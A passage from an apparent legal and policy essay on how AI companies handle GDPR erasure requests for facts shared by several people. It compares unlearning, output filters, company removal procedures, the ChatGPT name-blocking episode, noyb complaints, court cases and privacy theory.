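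$$V_t(\varepsilon_t) = \max_{\varepsilon_{t+1}}\left[R_t(\varepsilon_t,\varepsilon_{t+1}) + V_{t+1}(\varepsilon_{t+1})\right]$$

where the maximum is over the values that keep the total leakage within the limit. Stricter limits mean more blanks. Even the best algorithm cannot avoid that tradeoff, though it can keep more data than simpler ones at the same level of leakage.

The theory can't determine what to remove for Camila. A family is not a chain of 0s and 1s, a company rarely knows exactly how facts are correlated, and the algorithm redacts records instead of changing a model's weights. Its measure of utility also counts every item equally, no matter whom the item is about. Still, the point about blanks applies to her case. If a model can name the father of everyone in the Ross family except Wyatt, the gap suggests that someone had a reason to hide who Wyatt's father is.

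### Whether the law requires it

A company might object that it doesn't have to prevent such inferences. Article 17 covers only data concerning Camila, and Wyatt's parentage, judged by its content, concerns Wyatt and Xavier. Massny and colleagues call limiting inference a "stronger notion" of the right to be forgotten, which suggests that the ordinary right may not require it. Sun and colleagues read Article 17 as requiring that nobody be able to recover the person from the remaining evidence, but they present this as a principle for designing their benchmark and cite no ruling for it.

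The best reply depends on who makes the inference. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Camila's children, and the model answers "Wyatt" by combining the facts of her marriage and Wyatt's parentage. The company's own system has then produced personal data about Camila, and it makes little difference to her whether the model recalled one fact or combined two. The European Data Protection Board's test for anonymous models gives this reply some support because it covers what people can obtain by querying a model, but applying the test to a single inferred fact would extend it.

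The reply is weaker if the user makes the inference. A user who has read about the marriage in a newspaper may ask only who Wyatt's father is. The model's answer is about Wyatt and Xavier, and the user makes the connection to Camila.

Even if the company must stop its model from making the inference, it may not need to remove a fact about Wyatt. It could remove the marriage, which is Camila's data, and keep the record of who Wyatt's father is. The company would need a further reason to remove the parentage instead, and a more favorable result in DUMIC's calculation is not a legal reason.

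## Blocking answers and leaving the model unchanged

A company can filter a model's output instead of changing its weights, which avoids having to choose which facts to remove. Unlearning can make a model forget Xavier's job or a stranger's marriage, but a filter could not, because the model would keep every fact about Camila and her family. The filter's effect on other people depends on how broadly the company blocks answers.

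### From a request to a blocked answer

For Camila, the process would run roughly like this:

1. She sends the company a request, with proof of her identity and examples of answers that mention her.
2. Staff decide whether to grant it.
3. The company turns the decision into a rule that software can apply, such as "stop any answer that contains 'Camila Flores'".
4. Whenever someone uses the chatbot, the software compares the text with the rule.
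5. If the text matches, the user gets an error message, a refusal or an answer with a passage missing.

The wording of the rule matters most to the co-subjects. The simplest rule is a list of names, which software can match quickly and with little computation. But it can't distinguish Camila from another woman with the same name, or an answer about her from one that mentions her in passing. A second language model could read each exchange and judge whether it reveals the fact being blocked. That would allow narrower rules, but the second model would make mistakes. To recognize Camila, it would also need details such as her town and the name of her husband, Xavier, so the company would have to keep data about him too.

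The software can act on the prompt, on the answer or on web search results. A name list applied to prompts would stop "Who is Camila Flores?" but let through "Who is Xavier Ross's wife?", which doesn't contain her name. The same list applied to answers would catch her name whatever the question was. But chatbots usually display words as the model produces them, so the software may have to erase text the user has already started reading.

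OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may search the web and cite what it finds. It could therefore name Camila even if its model had never learned about her, and unlearning could not prevent that. OpenAI could discard pages that mention her before the model reads them, much as a search engine delists a result. But if it discarded Xavier's page, ChatGPT would also lose that page as a source for what he teaches.

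### What companies ask for and what they weigh

OpenAI lets people ask it to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's responses if they believe the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. It calls this an "erasure", "right to be forgotten" or "objection" request, although it offers only to stop the information from appearing. Applicants don't need an account, and a legally authorized representative can apply for someone else. Xavier could not apply for Camila without her authority, but he could ask on his own behalf to keep the marriage out of responses, because it is information about him too.

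An applicant must supply the details that appear in responses, links to the chats, precise reasons for removal and proof of identity, such as a government ID. In the version of the procedure that was online in early June 2026, OpenAI listed nine factors it may consider:

- the person's role in public life
- whether the information is accurate
- whether it is still relevant
- how sensitive it is
- the public interest in keeping it available
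- its effect on the individual
- whether it comes from an official source
- whether it concerns crimes or other misconduct
- whether it relates to someone who was a child when it was created or published

No factor is decisive, and a single heavily weighted one can outweigh several others.

None of the nine factors is about the interests of another person described by the same information. The factor about children comes closest, because its wording isn't limited to the applicant. It would favor blocking the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. OpenAI could consider Xavier's interest in the marriage among the "other relevant interests" that it balances against privacy, but the two examples it gives are freedom of expression and the public interest. Neither fits a private man who wants a chatbot to describe his family correctly.

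The procedure also gives Xavier no obvious way to object. OpenAI may contact the applicant for more information, but it doesn't mention contacting anyone else. It assesses accuracy from what the applicant sends and cannot investigate disputed facts. If Camila claimed that the marriage had ended and Xavier disagreed, OpenAI would have only her evidence.

Dana is in a better position, mostly by luck. OpenAI considers information more likely to remain relevant if it is closely connected to someone's professional activities. It might refuse to hide the joint paper because of Camila's own career, without considering Dana.

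Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also decides case by case. It asks for details such as the applicant's name, the prompt, the response and any web addresses involved, and it may refuse if keeping the information available is in the public interest. Its policy for people who are not registered users allows one month to answer a request under the GDPR, or up to three if the request is complex. Anthropic promises a reasonable effort to correct false outputs but cautions that this may not always be possible. An archived Anthropic notice also describes training Claude not to repeat personal data from its training text, even when a user asks for it. This approach needs no list of applicants, but it doesn't let Camila choose which facts to hide.

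Google's privacy page for its Gemini apps, updated on 26 October 2026, covers requests to remove content, objections to the processing of personal data and requests to correct inaccurate responses. Meta has used a form with three options, according to Tom's Guide's *How to stop Facebook from training its AI on your data*. People could ask to access, download or correct information about them that Meta had obtained from third parties for training, ask to delete it, or report a concern about a response.

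Meta has been more explicit about information that involves other people. In a copy of its objection form that a user saved in 2025, Meta says it may still use information about someone who objects, for example if another person mentions them in a public post or shares a public photo of them. If Camila objected, Meta could still train on Xavier's public post about their anniversary. In practice, the person who posts a shared fact decides whether it is available for training.

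A company can also filter the text it uses to train future models, but it first has to find the relevant passages. *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a complaint by someone who had asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training. OpenAI replied that it had no index of its training data by person, and that it could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but could not find every passage about someone. It found no match for the complainant's address and agreed to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs. The complainant did not respond further, so the commission treated the case as settled. A search for Camila's email address would miss Xavier's page, which gives her name but not the address.

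### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not produce the name "David Mayer". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbot would start to answer "Who is David Mayer?", then erase its text and display an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, caused the same error. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. OpenAI's developer services did not block the names, which is good evidence that the block was part of ChatGPT and that the model's weights were unchanged.

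OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted the block by 3 December. It did not answer questions about the names from Ars Technica, which thought the other blocks probably followed complaints about false statements, since ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley and a prison sentence for Hood. But Turley had not sued, and he told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. A company can evidently block someone's name without that person asking for it or being told.

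The block affected people who had nothing to do with any complaint. Ars Technica estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people might be called David Mayer. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reported that ChatGPT refused to acknowledge the name when one user entered it as their own. A teacher with a student named David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Ars Technica also expected ChatGPT to fail when asked about web pages that contained a blocked name, including the Ars Technica article itself.

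A name block can also hide facts that favor the person it is meant to protect, as happened with Hood. Hood, an Australian mayor, had worked at Note Printing Australia, a company owned by the country's central bank. His lawyers told Fortune (2023) that he had reported the bribery there and had never faced charges. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements about him, but by mid-2023 ChatGPT would not produce his name at all. This kept it from calling him a criminal, but also from crediting him with exposing the bribery in any account of the case.

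A visible block can also draw attention to the people it might be about. ZME Science reported that internet users speculated that David Mayer de Rothschild had asked OpenAI to remove him, and he had to deny it publicly. Few strangers would notice a block on a private person like Camila, but her relatives and colleagues might, and they would be the most likely to guess the reason.

The episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles ordinary requests, because the company called its best-known block a mistake, but it is stronger evidence of what happens when software blocks a name in every context. It also shows that a block can be easier to reverse than unlearning. OpenAI restored the name about a week after users began discussing it. If Xavier objected to a block on his marriage, a company could remove it just as easily, whereas a model that had unlearned the marriage might need further training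 to learn it again.

### Two complaints about false answers

The Vienna-based privacy organization noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI that test whether blocking is enough. In the first, from April 2024, a public figure wanted OpenAI to correct or erase a date of birth that ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI argued that it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. noyb objected that the false information would remain in the system, and that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as much as to data it shares.

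Another issue in the complaint was whether a company can block one detail about a person without blocking the rest. A list of blocked names can't do this, because it would hide every correct fact about the person along with the false date. A filter could block answers that contain both the name and the false date, but it couldn't supply the correct date, and the model might then produce a different false one.

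Camila's marriage is easier to filter in one respect, since she wants the information withheld, not corrected. But the filter would still have to recognize the relationship between two people, which people can express in many more ways than a date.

The second complaint involved Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, and his family. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), when he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. No one had ever accused him of a crime. But he does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, as ChatGPT stated, and the age gap it gave between the two murdered boys was about the same as the gap between his own sons.

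The invented murders are arguably the sons' personal data as well as Holmen's, because readers could identify the boys through their father. noyb, which represented only Holmen, asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model to produce accurate results about him. It also requested a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggested a fine.

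Blocking Holmen's name would hide the murder story from users, but it would not produce the accurate results that noyb wants. It is also unclear what those results should include. If ChatGPT correctly said that Holmen has three sons, it would also reveal something about his children, who may prefer not to be mentioned.

ChatGPT now looks people up online when users ask who they are, which solved the immediate problem before any regulator did. The organization noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT has stopped repeating the story about Holmen, but remains concerned that the false information may still be in the model.

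Neither complaint has produced a decision. noyb's timeline of the 2024 case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Austrian authority concluded it did not have sole jurisdiction and that Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* case list still showed the case as pending in October 2026. Ireland had also taken over the Holmen complaint by June 2025, according to noyb's timeline, and Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that Ireland was still handling it in October 2026.

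Other enforcement has not settled the question either. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that Italy fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, in the only final European decision about the launch of generative AI, and that a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. That case was mainly about the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks. Regulators seem to regard filters as useful. After long discussions with the Irish regulator, Meta adopted output filtering as one of several safeguards before it began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025. But a filter that helps justify training on everyone's posts may not be enough when one person requests erasure.

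### Three rules for Camila's facts

A company that blocks answers about Camila could use any of three rules. A name rule stops any exchange that contains "Camila Flores". A question rule stops answers to questions about her but allows her name in answers about other people. A link rule stops only answers that present her and Xavier as a couple. The table shows what each rule would do if the software applied it perfectly.

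| Request to the chatbot | Name rule | Question rule | Link rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Camila born? | Blocked | Blocked | Tucson |
| Who is Camila's husband? | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Who is Xavier's wife? | Blocked | Camila | Blocked |
| Is Xavier married? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who are Wyatt's parents? | Blocked | Xavier and Camila | Xavier and Camila |
| Who was Dana's coauthor? | Blocked | Camila | Camila |
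| What does Xavier teach? | Chemistry | Chemistry | Chemistry |
| Write Dana's biography from her CV | Blocked | Written | Written |
| Who is this other Camila Flores? | Blocked | Answered | Answered |

The name rule hides the most about Camila but also does the most harm to other people. Dana can't get help with a biography that credits her coauthor, and a different Camila Flores has the same problem as the David Mayers. Even the answer about Xavier's job is blocked if the model adds that he lives on the coast with his wife, Camila Flores. The company could reduce this harm by deleting only the sentence that names her, or by exempting documents that users supply. The rule still doesn't block descriptions that identify her without her name, such as "the chemistry teacher's wife".

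Under the question rule, almost all information about Xavier and Dana stays available. The rule suits a requester who mainly wants to stop strangers from looking her up, and it is similar to European search delisting, which applies to searches for a person's name. But anyone who asks about Xavier can still learn about the marriage, so the rule does little for someone who wants to keep the relationship private. The company would also have to decide whom a question is about, since a request like "Tell me about the Ross family" could be about all three.

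The link rule best fits a request to hide only the marriage. It doesn't affect Dana or other people called Camila Flores, and nearly all of the harm falls on Xavier, because the chatbot can no longer name his wife. The chatbot would still name Camila and Xavier as Wyatt's parents, which is some evidence of their relationship. The company could add another rule to block Camila's link to Wyatt, but then answers about Wyatt would leave out his mother.

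A complete request would require a separate link rule for each of Camila's relationships, plus a rule for her birthplace, which involves no second person. Together, those rules would hide nearly as much about her as the name rule does, without affecting people who share her name. But they would also hide Xavier's, Wyatt's and Dana's connections to her, even though the model's weights had not changed.

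## How data protection law handles a request that affects others

Whether a company makes its model unlearn Camila's marriage or blocks answers about it, her husband, Xavier, loses something too. The GDPR protects other people most clearly when someone asks to get or move a copy of shared data, and less clearly when someone asks to erase it.

### Copying, moving and erasing

The GDPR treats other people's interests differently under each of Camila's rights:

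| Right | Protection for other people |
|---|---|
| To get a copy of her data (Article 15) | The copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others |
| To move her data to another service (Article 20) | The same condition applies |
| To have her data erased (Article 17) | No general condition, only five listed exceptions |
| To restrict the use of her data (Article 18) | The company may still use the data to protect another person's rights |
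| To object to processing (Article 21) | None by name, but the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds that override her interests |

If Camila asked a messaging service for a copy of her conversations with Dana, the service might leave out some of what Dana wrote because of Article 15(4). Article 20(4) could have the same effect if Camila moved the conversations to a competitor. Article 17, which covers erasure, has no equivalent provision. Once Camila has a valid ground for erasure, the service must erase the data unless an exception applies, and none of the exceptions mentions other people whom the data describe.

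The difference probably exists because a copy can give someone else Dana's data, whereas erasure reveals nothing about her. Xavier has the opposite complaint, because he wants people to keep learning something about him from the model.

Legislators could give him more protection. Article 23 lets EU or national law limit the right to erasure where that is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights and freedoms of others. A company can't invoke Article 23 without such a law.

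The GDPR also doesn't entitle Xavier or anyone else to stay in a company's model, so the company could remove him for its own reasons. But he can demand that any data it holds about him be accurate. If unlearning made the model generate the false statement that he is single, he could ask for a correction under Article 16. Restoring the information about his marriage would correct the error but undo Camila's erasure, so the company would have to find another way, such as making the model decline to answer.

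Xavier has a somewhat better argument if the model also forgets that he teaches chemistry. The GDPR counts erasing data as processing, so the company needs a legal basis for erasing his data too. Its duty to carry out Camila's request can justify removing information about the marriage but not about his job, which is not her data. Article 5 also requires companies to protect personal data against accidental loss. But a company that is free to delete the information about his job on purpose would probably face little penalty for losing it by accident.

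### Records about two people

When someone requests a copy of their data, an organization may have to weigh the requester's interests against those of another person the data describes. Guidance from Ireland's data protection authority, the DPC (2025), covers "mixed" records, which contain personal data about both the requester and someone else, such as medical records or counseling notes that also describe a spouse, a former partner or a child. The requester's right of access does not automatically outweigh the other person's rights. An organization that withholds information must base its decision on evidence about the particular case and record its reasons. A risk of harm to a spouse or child can justify withholding, and the DPC presumes that an organization can restrict access if disclosure is highly likely to cause significant harm.

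A single piece of information can be about two people. An opinion, for example, is about both the person who holds it and the person it describes. *A Balancing Act* (2025), a summary of the guidance by the law firm RDJ, explains that the organization should first try to satisfy both people, for example by redacting part of the information. If that fails, it must decide whose rights prevail, and it should withhold the information only if disclosure would harm the other person more than refusal would harm the requester.

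The DPC's *Case Studies 2025* describes a dispute over such a record. A former employee of a pastoral center that offered counseling asked the center for a record containing their personal data. The center withheld the whole record because it also contained data about a counseling client. The DPC accepted that the center had weighed the two people's interests thoroughly but considered a complete refusal disproportionate. It cited a CJEU ruling that people are entitled to a faithful and intelligible reproduction of their data, which can be an extract or a summary if a record involves others. The center then released a redacted version.

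This solution is hard to apply to Camila's marriage. The center could separate most of what the record revealed about each person, but a company can't divide the marriage into a part about Camila and a part about Xavier.

### A patient, a doctor and one report

In the English case *DB v General Medical Council*, a patient had complained about treatment by Dr B to the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors. The GMC obtained an expert report that largely supported the doctor, closed the complaint and gave the patient a summary. The patient then asked for the full report, which both sides agreed was entirely about the patient and Dr B.

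Dr B objected through lawyers, partly because the report might help the patient bring a claim. In October 2014, a GMC manager decided the patient should have it anyway. He thought that the report was unlikely to help much in court and that the patient needed it to decide whether to ask for a review. He recommended telling Dr B's lawyers before sending it, so they could take action. The High Court blocked disclosure in 2016, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision by a majority in June 2018, according to the IAPP's *UK Court of Appeal reverses High Court decision on subject access requests*.

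The case fell under the UK's 1998 Data Protection Act, which allowed disclosure without the other person's consent if it was "reasonable in all the circumstances". In the judgment, available from the National Archives, Lord Justice Sales rejected the High Court's view that the balance should start in favor of the person who objected to disclosure. Both people's interests came from the right to private life, and neither had automatic priority. The organization had to weigh them, and if the arguments were perfectly balanced, it should withhold the information.

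Sales considered the patient's interest stronger. The patient wanted to check that the expert had used accurate information about him, and Dr B had little privacy left to protect because the patient already knew who had treated him and how. Lord Justice Irwin, who dissented, thought an organization should start from the objection and then decide what is reasonable. He also found no sign that the GMC had properly considered Dr B's privacy.

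Dr B knew about the request, could object in writing and had time to go to court before the GMC disclosed anything. Article 17 gives Xavier no comparable opportunity.

The rule for perfectly balanced arguments wouldn't help him either. It favored objectors under the 1998 Act because an organization needed a positive reason to disclose information about them. But a company that receives a valid erasure request under Article 17 needs a reason to keep the data, so a tie would presumably favor Camila.

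### Whose interests can defeat an erasure request

The five exceptions in Article 17 cover freedom of expression and information, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Some could help a co-subject indirectly. For example, a company might keep information about Dana's prize because the public has an interest in knowing who won it. That argument is weaker for information about the marriage of two private people.

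The exception for legal claims isn't limited to the company's own claims, so Xavier might argue that he needs evidence of the marriage to claim a pension. But a marriage certificate would be far better evidence than a chatbot's answer, so it would be hard to show that keeping the fact in the model is necessary for his claim.

*One-Stop-Shop thematic case digest* (Mantelero, 2026), commissioned by the EDPB, is the fullest survey of how regulators apply these rules. It covers 551 cross-border decisions on erasure and 80 on objections. The interests it lists that could outweigh erasure include freedom of expression, debt collection, airline passenger records and public registers. They do not include another person's wish to keep data that also describes them.

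An author asked a website to remove its page about his old book, along with data about his authorship, a request similar to Camila's wish to hide her joint paper. Mantelero lists this request among cases where people use data protection law to pursue other interests. If such a book had two authors, removing the page would also remove the other author's credit, much as forgetting Camila's coauthorship would affect Dana.

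The DPC describes three cases in which it found grounds to refuse erasure. An occupational health provider kept medical records in case it had to defend itself before a professional regulator. An employer kept a rejected applicant's file for 12 months in case of a discrimination claim. A news organization kept articles about a recent criminal conviction. In each case, the interest in keeping the data belonged to the organization or the public. Nobody appears to have raised a co-subject's interest, so these cases are weak evidence that one would fail.

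Organizations have trouble even with the listed exceptions. For the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), 32 authorities collected answers from 764 organizations about how they handle erasure requests. More than a dozen authorities found problems with how organizations handled the exceptions. Some organizations applied an exception without considering the individual case. Some relied on freedom of expression without documenting how they had weighed it against the request, and some couldn't report how many requests they had rejected.

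The EDPB recommends involving legal or compliance staff in refusals and recording the reasons. The seven recurring problems it identified include poor staff training and deleting data in backups, but not handling data about several people. An organization that follows this advice would document its own reasons for keeping Camila's data but might never ask what Xavier wants.

### Objections and the baptism register

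Xavier's interests can count for more under Article 21. AI developers usually train models without asking for consent and rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis. These can include the interests of a third party. Camila can object to this use of her data on grounds relating to her own situation. The company must then stop using the data, and erase it if she asks, unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests. Article 21 doesn't require those grounds to be the company's own, so the company could argue that Xavier has a strong interest in the model keeping the fact.

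The company can make that argument only if Camila relies on an objection. If it had processed her data unlawfully, for example, she could demand erasure on that ground, and the company could refuse only under one of the five exceptions. Whether anyone weighs Xavier's interests could therefore depend on whether the company handled Camila's data lawfully.

A case before the CJEU tests how this weighing works. A Belgian man baptized Catholic as a child asked the Diocese of Ghent to remove every reference to him from its registers and files. The diocese recorded that he had left the Church and crossed out his data, which remained legible. Belgium's data protection authority ordered the diocese to erase the data. The diocese challenged the order, and a Brussels court referred questions to the CJEU.

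Advocate General Laila Medina gave the CJEU her non-binding opinion on the case on 1 October 2026. According to the press release *Abogada General Medina* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), she concluded that the man could in principle have his data erased by objecting. The Church could keep them only if it showed compelling legitimate grounds. Administering the sacraments properly might be such a ground, but the Belgian court would have to decide whether this required keeping the data and whether the Church's interests outweighed the man's. It should consider his reasons and how a refusal would affect him. Rijo (2026), in *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase*, reports that she did not accept crossing out the data as erasure if they remained legible.

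A baptism entry usually names parents and godparents as well as the person baptised. Yet the press release describes only two sets of interests for the Belgian court to weigh, the man's and the Church's. This suggests that a court could decide a dispute over a shared record without considering the other people named in it.

The Brussels court did ask, in questions published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, whether it matters that the register is a unique paper book with other people's details on the back of the page. Cutting out the man's entry would damage those records too. A model poses a similar problem, since the weights that produce the answer about Camila's husband also produce answers about strangers. If the CJEU decided that unavoidable damage to other records can limit erasure, AI companies could make the same argument, but they would have to prove the damage, which takes more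 work than showing what is on the back of a page.

Relatives also have an interest. COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, defends the registers partly for their value to genealogical research. Removing the record of one person's baptism could leave a gap in a descendant's family tree.

National authorities have reached different conclusions about whether the Church may keep baptism entries for people who leave. Mantelero cites French and Italian decisions that let the Church keep them, partly because people can have a note added saying they have left. In 2023, the Irish authority recognized the Church's interest in keeping baptism records, according to MLex's *Belgian GDPR questions over baptismal registers published by EU court* (2025). The Belgian authority, quoted in BvD's *Pursuing Religion Is a Fundamental Right, but So Is Data Protection*, objected to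 the lifelong processing of sensitive data about someone who had asked to leave the Church. The CJEU should rule in 2027, according to InfoVaticana's *El Tribunal de Justicia de la UE resolverá en 2027* (2026).

### When one of two legal bases disappears

Cormack most directly analyzes what happens when one person objects to the use of shared data. An organization needs a legal basis for processing each person's data, even when the same fact is about both people. A company that holds the fact that Camila and Xavier are married therefore needs a separate basis for each of them. If Camila successfully objects, the company loses its basis for her but keeps its basis for Xavier. Because the same fact is about both of them, continuing to hold it may be unlawful.

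On this view, Camila can succeed without a stronger claim than Xavier's, because the company needs both legal bases and she can remove one of them. Xavier can do the same, so even if Camila wanted the model to mention their marriage, his objection could remove the fact for both of them.

Cormack rightly says only that continued processing "may" be unlawful, because a company might still rely on an exception and the CJEU has not ruled on a conflict between two people described by the same fact. In Nowak, neither the candidate nor the examiner had asked for the shared comments to be erased.

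Article 18(2) of the GDPR allows an organization to use restricted data to protect another person's rights, so the drafters recognized that someone else might need data the requester wants out of use. But Cormack points out that Article 18 has no mechanism for telling that person when an objection or erasure may affect evidence they need.

Article 19 requires the company to tell those who received the data from it about the erasure, but being described by the data doesn't make Xavier a recipient. He might learn of the erasure only when the chatbot stopped naming his wife. Telling him earlier would disclose that Camila had made a request, and that fact is personal data about her. Cormack suggests further research on whether co-subjects should have a right to know about pending changes, and advises organizations to plan how they will respond to requests like Camila's.

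A dispute over Spickmich, a German website where pupils rated their teachers, shows how planning can reduce the conflict. Each rating was both information about a teacher and a pupil's opinion. The site accepted scores on fixed topics instead of free comments and limited access to pupils, teachers and parents with an interest in the school. Teachers could also block individual ratings, which Cormack regards as a stronger protection than the ordinary right to object. Germany's Federal Court of Justice approved the site in 2009.

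The teachers could use this control without the pupils' agreement. It worked well partly because each rating was a separate record, so blocking one didn't damage the rest. A developer that wanted to offer Camila similar control could do so much more easily with an output filter than by changing the model's weights.

### Restriction and anonymization

Cormack considers two alternatives to erasing shared data. One is restriction under Article 18, which lets an organization keep the data but prohibits most uses of it. People can request restriction while the organization checks disputed data or considers an objection. The EDPB also recommends it when an organization needs time to decide on an erasure request.

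Cormack thinks restriction could also continue indefinitely if two people dispute a fact and nobody can establish who is right, with the objecting person's account attached to the data for any remaining use. If Camila claimed that the marriage had ended and Xavier denied it, an organization with an ordinary database could mark the record as disputed and stop using it.

A model has no separate record to mark. An output filter comes close, since the GDPR's recitals suggest making data unavailable to users as one method of restriction. The company could remove the filter if Xavier won the dispute. However, the model would still use the same weights to answer every request, even one for a recipe. If that counted as using the restricted data, the company might have to stop running the model. A more practical reading would prohibit only answers that reveal the marriage, but it would stretch the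 rule that an organization may generally only store restricted data.

Article 18 might even help Xavier prevent erasure. When processing is unlawful, "the data subject" may oppose erasure and ask for restriction instead. Xavier is a data subject too, so he could try to use this right to preserve the record. But the article is written as if only one person's wishes matter, and it has no rule for when two people disagree. He would also need to learn of Camila's request before the record was erased.

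The other alternative is anonymization, which changes the data so that nobody can identify the requester from them. It works well for statistics, because a company could count married teachers without keeping Camila's name. In a record of her marriage, removing her name isn't enough, because "Xavier Ross's wife" still identifies her. To make Camila anonymous, the company would probably have to hide Xavier's identity too, which would make the record useless to him. Cormack recognizes that anonymization can harm the other person if they need the original data.

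Organizations often fail to anonymize even ordinary records properly. Several authorities told the EDPB that some only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which does not satisfy an erasure request. A model trained to say "his wife" instead of "Camila Flores" would have a similar weakness if it could still give her name in answer to another question.

### Hiding a page for one name

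Search engines offer the closest working example of how to divide access to a shared fact. Since the CJEU's 2014 ruling against Google, a successful applicant can have a page removed from the results of searches for their name. The page stays online, and people can still find it through other searches. If Google removed Xavier's page from the results for "Camila Flores", a search for "Xavier Ross" would still return it, including the sentence about their marriage.

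Delisting therefore gives Camila some privacy and harms Xavier little, since he loses only readers who would have reached his page by searching for her. The legal reasoning also suits chatbots. The judges in the 2014 case were concerned that a search for a person's name could produce a detailed profile of them. A chatbot that answers "Tell me about Camila Flores" creates much the same risk, while an answer about Xavier that mentions his wife creates less.

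How much protection a person gets can depend on the search terms. Mantelero describes an Irish complaint about pages that appeared when someone searched for the complainant's name together with place names. The search engine company replied that it didn't have to delist pages from searches with those extra terms. After Ireland's Data Protection Commission contacted it, the company agreed to delist the pages from searches for the complainant's current and previous legal names.

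The search engine's original position, which covered only searches for the name alone, would not make sense for a chatbot, because nearly every question about a person contains other words. The company would block "Camila Flores" but still answer "Whom did Camila Flores marry?" The question rule, which would block both, is the closest equivalent of delisting.

Search engines can also decide page by page. In another Irish case, someone who had served a 30-year prison sentence imposed in 1993 asked for more than 100 web addresses to be removed, and that number was reduced to 12 on public interest grounds. Delisting often applies only in Europe or in one country. A filter could be limited in the same way, but a change to a model's weights would affect everyone who used that version.

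Delisting is still an incomplete precedent, because a search engine hides a link to a page that someone else publishes. A model may contain the fact itself, and keeping that fact out of some answers may not count as erasing it.

### California's rule for households

Unlike Article 17, section 1798.145 of the California Consumer Privacy Act has a general rule that consumers' rights, including the right to deletion, must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of other people. A deletion request also doesn't cover information about the requester that belongs to another person or that the business keeps on that person's behalf. If Xavier stored a family tree with an online service, Camila could not use the Act to make the service delete her from it.

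The protection is less certain for a fact in a language model. An AI company that copied Xavier's web page is not keeping it on his behalf, and the Act doesn't explain when a fact about two people "belongs to" one of them. Xavier could argue that removing the fact of his marriage from the model adversely affects his rights, but he would first have to identify a right to have the model name his wife.

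The Act also lets a business rely on what the requester tells it about her rights, with no duty to look for other people who may have a claim to the information. Xavier would therefore be no better informed under the Act than under the GDPR. If he and Camila both claimed rights over the fact, the Act would not require the business to act on either claim.

For a few years, California required all members of a household to make a request together before a business could delete certain household information. The regulations took effect in August 2020 and covered information not held in a password-protected account. The business had to verify each person's identity and confirm that each still belonged to the household. For a child under 13, it also needed a parent's verified consent.

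Any adult member of the household could therefore block deletion by refusing to join the request. The rule would have helped Xavier only if the marriage counted as household information. The law now defines a household as people who live at the same address and share devices or services, so the rule fits data such as a home's energy use better than a biographical fact about two spouses. The rule would not have covered Dana, who lives elsewhere.

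California voters approved amendments in November 2020 that exempted household data from requests for access, correction and deletion, starting in January 2023. The state's privacy agency then removed the joint-request rule from its regulations. As a result, the right to deletion does not cover household data, whether one member asks or everyone in the home agrees.

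## Whether removal needs one person's consent or everyone's

The GDPR lets Camila ask for erasure alone, whereas California's former household rule required everyone in the home to join the request. Philosophers, lawyers and communication researchers disagree about how much say people should have over information they share. Most have written about whether one person may reveal a shared fact, and their arguments don't always apply to removing it.

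### Consent to disclose and consent to remove

Suppose Camila and Xavier are married, and a company needs both of them to agree before its model can reveal the marriage. Either of them could keep it hidden by refusing. If the company instead needed both to agree before removing the marriage from the model, either could block the removal. Requiring shared consent for a shared fact can therefore favor Camila or Xavier, depending on whether the consent is for revealing the fact or removing it.

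Requiring everyone's consent only for removal would be lopsided. Xavier's page alone was enough to put the marriage in the training data, and nobody asked Camila, but she would need his permission to take it out.

Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, distinguish two parts of the right to privacy that help explain the conflict, a claim to exclude others from one's personal information and a power to share it with them. In their main example, Peter takes a genetic test and announces online that he has a predisposition to heart disease. His identical twin, Carl, had kept the same result secret for years to protect both his own privacy and Peter's. Peter's power to share the result conflicts with Carl's claim to exclude others from it.

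Camila is in Carl's position and Xavier is in Peter's, except that Xavier doesn't have to stay silent if Camila gets her way, as Peter does if Carl gets his. Xavier can still tell anyone he likes that he is married to her, and he can leave his page online. His power to share the fact doesn't give him a claim to have a particular company keep sharing it for him.

Munch and Mainz don't say which twin should prevail. They argue that effects on other people could limit what someone may share, but only in very special cases such as this one. Their argument relies on the idea that a person's duties should depend on facts the person could in principle know. Peter knows that he and Carl have the same genes, but a driver who posts a photo of a car can't foresee that the photo will help an algorithm guess how other owners of that model vote.

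Like Peter, Xavier knows that naming his wife reveals something about her. But he could not be expected to know that mentioning the year he moved to the coast might help someone infer the marriage. That is a reason to make the company, rather than him, responsible for preventing such inferences.

### The case for deciding alone

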